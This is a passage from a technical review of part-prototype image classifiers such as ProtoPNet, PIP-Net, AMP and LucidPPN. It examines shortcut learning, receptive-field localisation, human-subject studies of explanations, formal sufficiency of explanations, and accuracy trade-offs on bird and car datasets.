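| Convolutional layers from | Ordinary training, original test photographs | Half the species compressed in training, same species compressed in the test | Half the species compressed in training, original test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.75 | 80.19 | 44.75 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.58 | 82.14 | 46.12 |
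| VGG-19 | 76.39 | 81.08 | 49.60 |

The last two columns differ only in the photographs of the compressed species, which make up about half of the test set, so the whole drop comes from those. ResNet-18's overall fall of 35 points therefore means a fall of about 71 points on the compressed species, and the other two networks fell by about 72 and 63 points on them. The networks also did better than ordinary ProtoPNets when the traces were present, probably because a trace of compression rules out half the species.

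So the networks relied heavily on compression, while their explanations showed heads and wings. The displayed patches do contain traces of compression, but nobody would pick them out as the reason for the match. Hoffmann and colleagues did plant this shortcut, and an ordinary network would probably have used it too. They also illustrate the fall in similarity with selected photographs and give no average. But the accuracy figures cover the whole test set, and they show that a user can inspect the pictures for signs of a shortcut and miss one this large.

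Hoffmann and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training new networks in which every training image had a 50% chance of being compressed, whatever its species. The similarities became much less erratic. On original photographs these networks scored 76.32%, 77.70% and 76.30%, which is between 1.9 points below and 0.6 points above ordinary training. The fix is easy to apply, but someone has to think of the artefact first. Hoffmann and colleagues worry more about medical images, where people are less likely to notice that a match makes no sense. They also found that deliberately crafted noise can make the network match patches that look nothing alike to people.

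Even when a match looks sensible, the reason for it may be unclear. *This Looks Like Those* notes that a comparison with a single training patch often leaves the underlying concept hard to identify. Nauta and colleagues, in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, tried to find out which visual property produces a match by changing one property of a photograph at a time:

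- To reduce contrast, they blended the photograph with its average grey.
- To reduce saturation, they blended it with its own greyscale copy.
- To change hue, they shifted every pixel's position on the colour wheel.
- To change shape, they warped the image along sine waves.
- To reduce texture, they applied a filter that removes fine detail but keeps outlines.

They tuned the five alterations so that each moved the training photographs by the same average distance in latent space. Otherwise, hue might have looked more important than shape simply because the change in hue was stronger.

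The importance of a property for one match is the similarity before the alteration minus the similarity after it, $g - \hat g$, measured at the same place in the image. A drop of 0.7 in a close match means that the alteration roughly doubled the squared distance. To describe a part in general, Nauta and colleagues average over all training photographs $k$, with more weight on those that match the part well:

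$$\phi = \frac{\sum_k (g_k - \hat g_k)\, g_k}{\sum_k g_k}$$

The weights are needed because most photographs don't contain the feature. If a part stands for a certain kind of beak, warping a photograph without that kind of beak barely changes the score, so a plain average would make shape look unimportant.

Some of the importance scores contradict what the pictures suggest. For a prototypical part that shows webbed feet, the scores indicate that hue matters most and shape hardly matters, although most people would guess that the part stands for the shape of the feet. For another part, which shows a red eye, hue has little importance. Nauta and colleagues checked both parts by finding the photographs from other species that matched them best. The first part's matches had red feet that were not webbed, and the second part's matches included black-eyed birds with dark and light stripes around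 the eye. This check is persuasive because it doesn't depend on the importance scores.

In other cases the scores differ between parts that look the same. The white pelican has several parts that a person could hardly tell apart, but in one test photograph, one of them depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and another on texture. Across all 2,000 parts, contrast and saturation had only moderate influence, while hue, shape and texture mattered a great deal for some parts and very little for others. No general rule would let a user guess the reason for a match without measuring it.

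Nauta and colleagues also found that some parts were redundant. Of the 9,000 pairs of parts belonging to the same species, 63 were identical and another 93 were nearly identical. When two parts are identical, the model counts one patch of the photograph twice, and the explanation lists it as two separate matches.

The importance scores also have weaknesses. Shifting the hue of a white, grey or black pixel leaves it unchanged, so a part that requires white feathers could get a hue score near zero even though it would never match a red bird. Smoothing texture may also blur shape, as Nauta and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that the scores are robust because scores from training and test photographs did not differ significantly, but the p-values they print are tiny, which would normally indicate a significant difference. The examples of the feet and the eye are better evidence than this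 test.

### Where the evidence lies in the photograph

ProtoPNet draws its rectangle by enlarging a 7 × 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph, as if each latent patch described only the 32 × 32 pixels beneath it. With VGG-16, however, each patch depends on a square 212 pixels wide, almost the full 224-pixel width of the photograph. VGG-16's layers form five blocks, each of which applies 3 × 3 filters two or three times and then halves the width of the grid. Each position depends on a square 6 pixels wide after the first block, and 16, 44, 100 and 212 pixels wide after the next four. ProtoPNet's extra layers use 1 × 1 filters, so they don't widen the square.

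A latent patch in the middle of the grid can therefore depend on about 90% of the photograph. One in the corner depends on about 30%, because much of its square falls outside the image. The average is 52.5%, which Carmichael and colleagues report as the mean receptive field for VGG-16 in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*. For most networks of ProtoPNet's kind, including those built on ResNet or DenseNet, the mean is 100%, so every latent patch can depend on every pixel. ProtoPNet nevertheless draws the rectangle around the top 5% of the enlarged map.

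A receptive field only limits which pixels can affect a latent position. Pixels near its centre may well count for more than those at its edge, but nothing in ProtoPNet's calculation ensures this. Carmichael and colleagues point out that swapping the rows and columns of the latent grid would break the link between latent positions and pixels. The swap would leave every logit unchanged, because ProtoPNet keeps only each part's best similarity and ignores its position. But the rectangles would move, and one at the top right would end up at the bottom left. The example is artificial, but it shows that the classifier does not use the rectangles' positions, which depend on an assumption about the convolutional layers.

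Carmichael and colleagues' own network, PixPNet, replaces this assumption with an algorithm that calculates exactly which pixels can affect each latent patch. Its heatmap gives each pixel the highest similarity of any latent patch that depends on it. This method can't help an existing ProtoPNet with a mean receptive field of 100%, because every pixel would get the same value.

PixPNet therefore also needs smaller receptive fields, which Carmichael and colleagues get by dropping the later convolutional layers. To decide where to cut, they measured the accuracy of several networks at intermediate layers on a small subset of ImageNet, looking for a depth at which a latent patch covers something like a head or a wing and the network still classifies well. The table shows PixPNet's percentage accuracy on uncropped bird photographs for two depths of each VGG network.

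| Convolutional layers from | Mean receptive field after four blocks | Accuracy | Mean receptive field after five blocks | Accuracy | Cost of the smaller field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 9.7 | 75.3 | 33.5 | 78.1 | 2.8 |
| VGG-16 | 15.7 | 76.4 | 52.5 | 79.8 | 3.4 |
| VGG-19 | 22.8 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 80.1 | 3.0 |

Removing one block lowers accuracy by about three points. Carmichael and colleagues describe this loss as very small and claim better interpretability "without sacrificing accuracy", but the quoted claim is true only in comparison with other part-prototype networks. PixPNet also differs from ProtoPNet in several other ways, such as measuring similarity by angle and removing duplicate parts. With all five blocks of VGG-19, PixPNet reached 80.1% accuracy on uncropped photographs, while Chen and colleagues' VGG-19 version of ProtoPNet reached 78.0% on cropped ones. The other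 changes may therefore make up for some of the accuracy lost with the smaller receptive field.

The most accurate PixPNet, at 81.8%, has a mean receptive field of 100% of the image. Carmichael and colleagues list it among the versions that locate object parts, but their own argument implies that it cannot. Only less accurate versions come with a guarantee that they locate parts.

They also found that in the published code for ProtoPNet and its successors, accuracy on the test photographs influences training. PixPNet uses a separate validation set for this purpose. The older networks' published accuracies may therefore be slightly too high, which would favour them in the comparison.

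Carmichael and colleagues tested whether the new heatmaps highlight the right pixels by starting from an image of random noise and restoring the photograph's pixels one at a time, beginning with those the heatmap ranked highest. If the ranking is good, the part's similarity should return to its original value after few pixels. With VGG-16 cut after four blocks, this took 7% of the pixels with the new map and 35.5% with ProtoPNet's. With VGG-19 cut at the same depth, it took 21.4% and 99.9%. The networks were all versions of PixPNet, so the test didn't measure how ProtoPNet's map performs on ProtoPNet itself. A photograph that is mostly noise is also unlike anything in the training data, which alone may distort the similarities computed from it. Still, the new map did better with all ten sets of convolutional layers tested.

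Another measure, consistency, uses the bird dataset's labels for beaks, wings and other body parts. A prototypical part counts as consistent if the region it marks contains the same body part in at least 80% of the photographs of its species in which that body part is visible. Carmichael and colleagues quote earlier work in which 24.9% of ProtoPNet's prototypical parts were consistent. PixPNet scores between 47.6% and 69.5%, depending on the convolutional layers.

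A part might fail this test because it matches wings in one photograph and feet in the next, or because the region is in the wrong place, and the score doesn't show which. To allow comparison, the test also uses a fixed region of 72 × 72 pixels, about a tenth of the image, whatever the size of the receptive field, which Carmichael and colleagues consider a notable weakness. Even so, a score of 24.9% is hard to reconcile with the idea that each of ProtoPNet's parts stands for something like "the head of a cardinal".

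### What people make of the pictures

Imperfect explanations might still help users, for example to catch the network's mistakes. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested this with nearly 1,000 participants and four kinds of explanation. Two came from the part-prototype networks ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, the second of which arranges its comparisons in a decision tree. The other two came from GradCAM, which produces heatmaps, and BagNet, a classifier that adds up evidence from small image patches.

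The explanations led people to trust the predictions, including the wrong ones, and people could not use them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. This is a serious failing in an explanation meant to support decisions.

ProtoPNet always finds a best match for each part, so its explanation for a wrong prediction may look as good as one for a right prediction. If it mistakes a clay-coloured sparrow for a Brewer's sparrow, the explanation shows two sparrows' heads side by side, which most people find convincing. Low similarity scores might help users notice the mistake, but most don't know what counts as low.

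Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to several features of the *HIVE* study. Participants gave ratings on a fine scale, which people may use differently. They saw the prototypical parts sorted by class, without the similarity scores that ProtoPNet uses to decide. They were also shown rectangles, which can include much of the bird even when the network responded to the background. *HIVE* judged some of the explanations by species labels, with no sign that the participants knew 200 kinds of bird.

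These are reasonable complaints about how *HIVE* measured the quality of the parts, but they matter less for the finding about wrong predictions. Many people who rely on a bird classifier cannot identify the bird themselves, so the participants' lack of expertise makes the test more realistic for that group. We can't generalise the result to ornithologists, who might do better.

Davoodi and colleagues ran their own experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. They trained ProtoPNet and five later part-prototype networks on images of birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and other animals, all with convolutional layers from ResNet-18. They outlined the area where the heatmap exceeded 70% instead of drawing a rectangle. They mostly asked participants to choose between two examples. In one version of each task, participants could also answer "both" or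 "none", which shows how often they found an example acceptable by itself, not just better than the other.

| Task | ProtoPNet | Range for the later networks |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a prototypical part as a relevant, identifying region | 65.5% | 51.8–95.2% |
| Accepting a part and the patch it matched as similar | 40.4% | 31.7–43.0% |
| Guessing the network's decision from its ten best matches | 96.0% | 48.8–92.9% |

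The first row concerns the prototypical part on its own. Participants saw an outlined region and imagined someone saying "this is a bird because of this part". They accepted about two thirds of ProtoPNet's parts and 95.2% of those from TesNet, the best of the later networks, so clear parts are possible.

The second row shows worse results for the whole family. Davoodi and colleagues took the parts that mattered most to each decision and showed people each part next to the region it had matched in a new photograph. For every network, people accepted fewer than half of the pairs, so the intended audience for "this looks like that" usually didn't see the resemblance. When participants had to choose between two pairs, they preferred ProtoPNet's 64.5% of the time, more often than those of any other network except TesNet. Most of the later designs had made this problem slightly worse.

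There are two reasons for some caution about the exact percentages. Participants first had to pass a qualifying test without error, and Davoodi and colleagues had decided the right answers, so people with a different idea of what makes a patch clear or similar were likely to be excluded. The study also had no human-matched pairs for comparison, so we don't know whether 60% or 95% would be a realistic target. It did include one method from outside this family of networks, ACE, which groups similar image regions without classifying anything. Participants accepted 30.6% of its pairs.

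Davoodi and colleagues found a possible explanation by accident. With only seven prototypical parts, one for each class of animal, TesNet still reached about 88% accuracy, yet the parts barely resembled the regions they matched. To classify an image correctly, the network only needs the image to match the correct class's part slightly better than the other six, so even the best match can be poor. Training offers little reward for improving the match beyond that point. Any network trained to tell classes apart has this weakness.

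In the third task, participants saw the ten best matches for a photograph, ranked by similarity and each labelled with a number in place of a class name. They then guessed which class the network had chosen, and for ProtoPNet they were right 96% of the time. Davoodi and colleagues conclude that people understood how ProtoPNet reaches its decisions.

That reading is generous, because the instructions told people to look at the class numbers beside each pair. If seven of the ten matches carry the number 12, the answer is probably 12, and a person can work that out without looking at the birds. Davoodi and colleagues also removed every photograph for which using only the ten best matches would have changed the network's decision. So the task shows that people can read the tally of class numbers. ProtoPool, whose parts each belong to several classes, fails even this test, with a score of 48.8%.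 But people can follow the tally perfectly and, like the participants in *HIVE*, still be unable to tell whether the answer is right.

### How many matches a decision needs

Showing ten matches out of 2,000 is practical because nobody would look at all of them. Davoodi and colleagues tested whether ten are enough by removing all the other parts from the calculation and checking whether the decision stayed the same. It did in most cases for ProtoPNet, but in only 12% for ProtoPool. Keeping 100 of ProtoPool's 202 parts preserved only 39% of its decisions.

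In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard for explanations. An explanation gives certain facts about an image, such as its highest similarities to prototypes, and is sufficient if the network gives the same label to every image that fits those facts. Their abductive latent explanations are sets of similarities that meet this standard. "Abductive" refers to a line of work in logic-based explanation that looks for facts that guarantee a conclusion, and "latent" means that the facts concern the network's internal vectors rather than single pixels.

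They illustrate the idea with an invented network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. It has five prototypical parts, and for one photograph it computes the following similarities:

| Prototypical part | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor's beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back and white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
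| Royal's beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

Multiplying and adding gives 47 points for emperor and 115 for royal. An explanation limited to the best match would be that the bird has a royal penguin's beak, with a similarity of 8. It would also imply that no other similarity is above 8.

Suppose that another photograph has the same 8 for the royal's beak, but 6 for the emperor's beak and 7 for the neck patch. The royal penguin still gets 115 points, but the emperor gets 137 and wins. The explanation fits both photographs, even though the network labels them differently. Soria and colleagues call such explanations misleading, or optimistic.

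Adding the second-best match solves the problem in this example. If the list includes the neck patch at 3, every unlisted similarity must lie between 0 and 3. In the worst case for the royal penguin, the emperor's beak and the black back both score 3 and the yellow crest scores 0. Then the royal gets 80 + 15 = 95 points and the emperor gets 30 + 30 + 21 = 81. The royal penguin still wins, so the two listed similarities guarantee the decision.

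In general, an algorithm adds matches to the list in order of similarity. After each addition, it takes each rival class in turn and sets the unlisted similarities to the permitted values that most favour that rival. It stops when the predicted class outscores every rival, even in that rival's most favourable case. Because the last layer is linear, this takes simple arithmetic, while the corresponding calculation on pixels requires slow theorem-proving software.

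The lists turned out to be long. For ProtoPNet on the bird dataset, the average was 239 similarities out of 2,000. The follow-up paper *Beyond $L_2$* trained another ProtoPNet with nearly the same accuracy and found an average of 314, with a standard deviation of 218. The averages for other datasets vary widely:

| Dataset | Average in 2025 | Average in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 239 | 314 |
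| 102 kinds of flower | 288 | 199 |
| 37 breeds of cat and dog | 78 | 99 |
| 196 car models | 25 | – |
| Handwritten digits | 9 | – |

Soria and colleagues conclude from such figures that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations, which have ten matches, are misleading. An average alone can't establish this, because a few very long lists could produce the average of 12.3 for correctly classified cars even if most lists had fewer than ten entries. For birds, though, a typical explanation with ten matches does seem to fall well short of a guarantee.

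A simplified case shows why the explanations get long. Suppose that each part has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for all others. If the ten highest similarities all belong to the predicted species, listing those ten is enough, because no rival's part can score above the tenth and so no rival's total can be higher. Now suppose that two of the bird's parts are feet, hidden in the grass, and that the other eight parts each score 4. Listing those eight guarantees 32 points, but a rival's ten parts could each score up to 4, for a total of 40. The list has to continue through other species' parts until no unlisted part can score above about 3.2. Among dozens of similar songbirds, many parts may score higher than that.

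This worst case is stricter than real photographs require, because the algorithm lets every unlisted similarity take any value in its range, in any combination, including combinations that no photograph could produce. For example, it allows a bird to match an albatross's head and a hummingbird's head equally well, even if no real bird could. A shorter list might often guarantee the decision for all real photographs, but proving this would be much harder. Davoodi and colleagues' test errs in the opposite direction, because removing all the weaker matches also removes most of the evidence for rival species. The number of matches a decision depends on probably lies between the two results.

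Soria and colleagues tried to shorten the lists by using the geometry of latent space. If a latent patch $z$ is at distance 1 from a cardinal's head, and the cardinal's head is at distance 5 from a gull's foot, then the patch must be between 4 and 6 away from the gull's foot. In general, for two parts $p_i$ and $p_j$,

$$|d(z, p_j) - d(p_j, p_i)| \;\le\; d(z, p_i) \;\le\; d(z, p_j) + d(p_j, p_i).$$

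One listed distance thus limits many unlisted ones. But each entry now concerns one part and one position in the photograph, so a bird has 98,000 possible entries. Explanations needed an average of 671 entries for correctly classified birds but all 98,000 for misclassified ones, so the geometry did not help with the misclassified birds.

The lists based on the highest similarities were also longer for mistakes, averaging 352 entries for misclassified birds and 217 for correctly classified ones. For cars, the averages were 141 and 12. Soria and colleagues suggest that the length of the list could signal uncertainty. That would give users the kind of warning that *HIVE*'s participants could not get from the pictures. But these averages don't show how much the lengths overlap between correct and incorrect classifications, and the gap between the top two logits might give the same warning with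 less work.

A list of 200 or 300 matches is too long to be a useful explanation for a person. Soria and colleagues agree, but they attribute the length to the networks rather than to a fault in their method. The follow-up, *Beyond $L_2$*, partly supports them, because the same procedure gave much shorter lists for other network designs. Lists for PIP-Net, a later network with few non-zero weights in its last layer, averaged 18 entries on the bird dataset.

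## Later part-prototype networks and what they repair

ProtoPNet gives every bird species ten prototypical parts, whether or not the species needs that many, and no term in its training loss keeps the ten distinct from one another. Its similarity scores mix colour with shape, and training has to adjust the convolutional layers as well as the parts. Later networks each address one or two of these defects, but usually do worse in some other respect.

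### Too many prototypes

A short list of prototypes is easy to understand only if each prototype represents one thing. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) give the example of clip-art scenes of two children, who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog and sad otherwise. A network trained only to match images of the same class can learn one prototype that responds to both suns and dogs. It could then classify every scene correctly even though its explanations matched a sun with a dog.

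PIP-Net's training therefore starts without class labels. A program makes two altered copies of each photograph, with changes that a person would consider minor, and training pushes the network to assign each patch to the same prototype in both copies. These learned prototypes are not stored vectors like ProtoPNet's. Each one is a channel of the final feature map, and a softmax over the channels turns the numbers at each position into shares that add up to one. If $z'_{h,w}$ and $z''_{h,w}$ are the shares for the same patch in the two copies, and the grid has $H \times W$ positions, the alignment loss is

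$$L_A = -\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w} \log\left(z'_{h,w} \cdot z''_{h,w}\right).$$

If a patch belongs entirely to the same channel in both copies, the dot product is 1 and the loss is 0. If it is split evenly between the same two channels in both, the dot product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, even though the copies agree perfectly. Minimising the loss therefore also encourages the network to assign each patch to a single prototype.

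The network could still reach zero by putting every patch of every image in one channel. A second loss prevents this by requiring each of the $D$ prototypes to appear somewhere in every batch of training images:

$$L_T = -\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d} \log\left(\tanh\left(\sum_b p_{b,d}\right) + \varepsilon\right)$$

Here $p_{b,d}$ is the highest share that prototype $d$ reaches anywhere in image $b$. A prototype that appears fully in one image of the batch adds about 0.27 to the sum, and one that appears fully in two adds about 0.04. Further appearances make almost no difference, so the network can keep a prototype for a rare beak as well as one for common sky.

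PIP-Net first uses class labels in the second stage of training. It multiplies each prototype's highest share by a weight for each class and adds up the products. The weights cannot be negative, and most end up at zero. Nauta and colleagues get these zeros by changing how training turns scores into probabilities. Suppose three classes score 1.2, 6.5 and 2.1. An ordinary softmax gives the second class a probability of 0.983, so reducing the weights behind the other two would barely lower the loss. During training, PIP-Net first replaces each score $o$ with $\log(o^2 + 1)$. The probabilities are then proportional to $o^2 + 1$, and the second class gets only about 0.85, so reducing the irrelevant weights still lowers the loss appreciably.

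On the bird dataset, PIP-Net classified 84.3% of test photographs correctly with 495 prototypes, compared with ProtoPNet's 2,000. Its backbone, the existing network that supplies the convolutional layers, was ConvNeXt-Tiny. A photograph contained about ten relevant prototypes on average, four of which counted towards the predicted class. PIP-Net can also leave an image unclassified, because an image with no familiar parts scores near zero for every class. A version trained on pets, with thresholds that accepted 95% of pet photographs, accepted 0.9% of car photographs but 12.9% of bird photographs.

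Nauta and colleagues checked whether each prototype stands for one thing by calculating how often its ten best-matching patches contained the same labelled body part. On test photographs, this score, called purity, averaged 0.93 for PIP-Net and 0.46 for ProtoPNet. Much of that gap comes from the backbone, since PIP-Net scored only 0.65 with a ResNet, the type ProtoPNet used in the comparison. PIP-Net also benefits from enlarging ConvNeXt's feature map from 7 × 7 to 26 × 26 positions. In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) found that purity dropped to 0.34 when they went back to 7 × 7 and retrained only the last stage of the backbone.

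### Several prototypes in the same place

Networks with a fixed set of prototypes for each class tend to have duplicates among them. Zhu, Fan and colleagues observe in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* that prototypes usually focus on repetitive concepts. *Diverse by Design* (Lin and Wright, 2026) shows a bird species for which six of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes depict nearly the same wing pattern.

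This can happen when a wing bar best distinguishes a warbler from similar species, because each of the warbler's ten prototypes then reduces the classification error most by moving towards the wing bar.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, add an explanation based on neural collapse. Late in training, a classifier's vectors for images of the same class tend to move towards their average. Prototypes that are free to move then drift towards that average until they are nearly parallel. The argument cannot hold in full, because complete collapse would make the latent patches for a head and a wing identical, so no network could separate them. But even partial collapse would draw the prototypes together.

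Their network, AMP, gives each class up to ten directions in latent space and keeps them at right angles to each other. The directions have length one and form the columns of a matrix $U_c$, so $U_c^\top U_c = I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. All matrices that satisfy this equation form a set called the Stiefel manifold. After each training step, the optimiser moves $U_c$ back onto this set, so two directions can never become parallel. Earlier networks used penalties to discourage similar prototypes, but the classification error could outweigh a penalty.

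AMP calculates the logit for class $c$ from the latent patches $f_{h,w}$ as

$$z_c = \sum_k \sigma_{c,k} \, \max_{h,w} \left(u_{c,k}^\top f_{h,w}\right)^2,$$

where $u_{c,k}$ is one of the directions and $\sigma_{c,k}$ is its weight. At every step, training subtracts a small amount from each weight, stopping at zero, which removes directions that a class does not need. Most bird photographs end up with three active prototypes and most car photographs with four.

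Two prototypes with perpendicular directions in latent space can still match the same wing in a photograph, because a latent patch halfway between those directions matches both equally well. Jia and colleagues therefore also penalise heatmaps that are spread out or overlap. Keeping the directions perpendicular still made the biggest difference in their tests. Without this, accuracy on birds fell from 88.4% to 85.2%, and consistency (how reliably a prototype marks the same body part) fell from 76.8% to 65.0%. Without the overlap penalty, the figures were 88.1% and 74.6%.

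The square in the formula is a weakness because a latent patch that points in exactly the opposite direction to a prototype scores as highly as one that points the same way. A high score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the patch resembles the prototype.

Jia and colleagues did not calculate a score for diversity. They asked 50 people to rate, among other things, how distinct the marked regions were, and AMP got better ratings than ProtoPNet and TesNet. Lin and Wright instead measure diversity automatically, using the bird dataset's labels for body parts. In their measure, a prototype covers a body part if its active region includes more than 20% of that part. Coverage combines the share of prototypes that cover at least one part with the share of parts that at least one prototype covers. Diversity is

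$$1 - \frac{\text{Redundancy} + \text{Imbalance}}{2}.$$

Redundancy is the overlap between the regions of prototypes that cover the same part. Imbalance is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, applied to the number of prototypes on each part.

Lin and Wright's network, DAPL, has ten attention heads, parallel units that each combine information from across the image in a different way. Each species has ten prototypes, one for each head. In one version, training also uses masks that separate the bird from the background, and penalises prototypes that respond mostly to background.

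| Network, all with DenseNet-161 | Accuracy | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.1% | 0.443 | 0.152 |
| PixPNet | 76.7% | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| DAPL | 81.6% | 0.589 | 0.277 |
| DAPL with masks | 81.7% | 0.596 | 0.427 |

More than half of DAPL's gain in diversity over ProtoPNet comes from the masks, which ProtoPNet did not have.

A network can also get a high diversity score when its prototypes all respond to the same region. Suppose all ten prototypes respond to the entire bird. Every body part then has ten prototypes, so imbalance is 0, and the regions overlap completely, so redundancy is 1. Diversity is 0.5, higher than for any network in the table, and coverage is a perfect 1. People who rated ten identical outlines would surely notice the problem, but such ratings are harder to reproduce.

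### Colour mixed with shape

Even when every prototype marks a different part of the bird, users can't tell whether a wing matched because of its colour or its shape. In *LucidPPN*, Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2025) changed the hues of bird photographs while keeping the brightness the same. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0%, although the birds' shapes were unchanged. PIP-Net's prototypes have high purity, but purity doesn't measure how much the model depends on colour.

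LucidPPN calculates its scores in two branches. One runs a grey version of the photograph through ConvNeXt-Tiny, and so can use only shape, texture and brightness. The other takes a colour version shrunk to the size of the feature map. Its 1 × 1 filters process every pixel separately, so this branch cannot detect shapes. For each prototype and position, both branches give a score between 0 and 1. LucidPPN multiplies the two scores, keeps each prototype's highest product, and averages these products over the $K$ prototypes of a class:

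$$\hat y_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max_{h,w}\left(S^{k,c}_{h,w}\, C^{k,c}_{h,w}\right)$$

$S$ is the score from the grey branch and $C$ is that from the colour branch. In one example, a photograph of a lazuli bunting gets grey scores of 0.9, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 and colour scores of 1.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9. The products are 0.90, 1.00, 0.81 and 0.72, which average 0.86. Because LucidPPN multiplies the scores, a bird of the right shape but completely the wrong colour gets a score close to zero. In the hue test, LucidPPN's accuracy fell from 81.9% to 71.7%, about a third of PIP-Net's drop.

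LucidPPN depends on a separate network, PDiscoNet, to determine which part of the bird each prototype should represent. PDiscoNet learns from class labels to divide images into parts. During training, a loss ties the first prototype of every species to PDiscoNet's first part, the second prototype to its second part, and so on. Users can then compare the heads or bellies of two species. PDiscoNet's mistakes carry over to LucidPPN, but when Pach and colleagues left out this supervision, accuracy fell markedly and the prototypes collapsed onto a single part.

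Separating colour from shape also lowers accuracy. On birds, LucidPPN reached 81.5%, while a network with a single full-colour branch that used PDiscoNet in the same way reached 86.6%. On cars, where the same model comes in many colours, the difference was only 0.3 points.

Pach and colleagues then tested the explanations on online workers. In the first study, 90 people answered ten questions each. They saw the evidence for a network's two most likely species, without numerical scores, and guessed which species the network had chosen. They were right 60.0% of the time with PIP-Net's explanations, 67.9% with LucidPPN's, and 69.9% with those from the single-branch network, which doesn't separate colour. Most of the improvement over PIP-Net therefore seems to come from matching up the body parts, as Pach and colleagues acknowledge.

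The second study, with 40 people, tested the separation itself. Participants rated how much colour had influenced LucidPPN's decision. Pach and colleagues counted colour as important if LucidPPN was right but its grey branch alone was wrong, and as unimportant if both were right. People who saw the grey patches, the coloured patches and a bar of typical colours were correct 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. When they also saw the scores, accuracy rose to 60.9%.

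Both studies used only photographs that the networks had classified correctly, so they cannot show whether LucidPPN would help people notice wrong predictions, which the participants in *HIVE* had failed to do.

### Cost and scale

PIP-Net, AMP and LucidPPN retrain their backbones, which takes time and has to be repeated for every new dataset. ProtoQuant does not retrain the backbone. Its first training stage builds a codebook, a list of learned vectors called codes. Training matches each latent patch to the code at the smallest angle to it and moves that code closer to the patch. The second stage adds non-negative weights between codes and classes, as in PIP-Net. On the bird dataset, one pass through the training data took 11.5 seconds, compared with 22.0 seconds when the backbone was trained too.

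ProtoQuant also works on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet test. With a ResNet-50 backbone it reached 77.9% accuracy, compared with 80.9% for the ordinary network. With the larger ConvNeXt-Large it reached 82.9%, compared with 84.1%. Janusz and colleagues also report good stability. On a benchmark that alters regions of a photograph, ProtoQuant lost 1.7 points of accuracy and ProtoPNet lost 8.2, though ProtoQuant's initial accuracy was much higher, at 87.9% compared with 76.4%.

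ProtoQuant gives up short, clear explanations. Its purity is only 0.47, and its decisions depend on many codes at once. When Janusz and colleagues kept only the ten codes with the highest weights for each bird species, accuracy fell from 87.8% to 67.2%. Further fine-tuning of this reduced version, which a person could realistically read, brought accuracy back up to 86.1%. The codes are also less closely tied to the training images than ProtoPNet's parts, because a code influenced by many patches ends up near their average, where there may be no real patch.

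*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) simplifies training differently, by fine-tuning the whole pretrained backbone in one stage with only the classification loss. Each class has five output channels of its own, and its prototypes are the fixed axes for those channels. A softmax over the channels of all classes makes their values at each position sum to one, so a patch that belongs fully to one prototype cannot belong to another.

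OPAL compares the image's vector $z$ with a fixed anchor $a_c$ for each class and picks the nearest anchor. This amounts to simple addition. Let $s_k$ be the highest share that channel $k$ reaches anywhere in the image, let $s$ be the vector of all these shares, and let $B_c$ be the five channels of class $c$. Then

$$\|z - a_c\|^2 = 2 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{5}\,\|s\|}\sum_{k \in B_c} s_k.$$

Since $\|s\|$ is the same for every class, OPAL always predicts the class whose five shares have the largest sum.

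Carretero and colleagues measure duplicate prototypes by counting how many different cells of the feature map a class's prototypes point to. Their collapse score runs from 0% if all the cells differ to 100% if they are all the same. On birds, the score was 77.3% without the softmax over channels and 1.7% with it. Neighbouring cells count as different, so five prototypes crowded around one eye could still score 0%.

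OPAL's predictions use no stored examples. A fixed axis has no visual content, and training patches only illustrate what activates each channel. PIP-Net has the same limitation, so in both networks "this looks like that" describes how the explanation is displayed, not how the prediction is calculated. OPAL's main results cover datasets with at most 200 classes, so its performance at the scale of ImageNet is uncertain. With five prototypes per class, ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need 5,000 channels to share each position.

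### Comparing the results

| Network | Defect addressed | Mechanism | Backbone | Accuracy on birds | Interpretability measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | Too many prototypes | Patch alignment and sparse weights | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 84.3% | Purity 0.93 |
| AMP | Duplicates | Directions at right angles | ResNet-50, pretrained on iNaturalist | 88.4% | Consistency 76.8% |
| DAPL | Duplicates and background | Separate attention heads and masks | DenseNet-161 | 81.7% | Diversity 0.427 |
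| LucidPPN | Colour mixed with shape | Two branches | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 81.5% | People's guesses 67.9% correct |
| ProtoQuant | Cost and scale | Codebook on an unchanged backbone | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.6% | Purity 0.47 |
| OPAL | Complicated training | Fixed axes and a softmax over channels | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.6% | Collapse 1.7% |

The accuracies do not give a fair ranking, because AMP's backbone was pretrained on iNaturalist, a large collection of wildlife photographs. AMP also crops each photograph to the bird and enlarges it to 448 × 448 pixels, four times as many pixels as the usual 224 × 224. LucidPPN and OPAL also crop to the bird, but use 224 × 224 images. With AMP's set-up and backbone, even ProtoPNet reached 84.0%.

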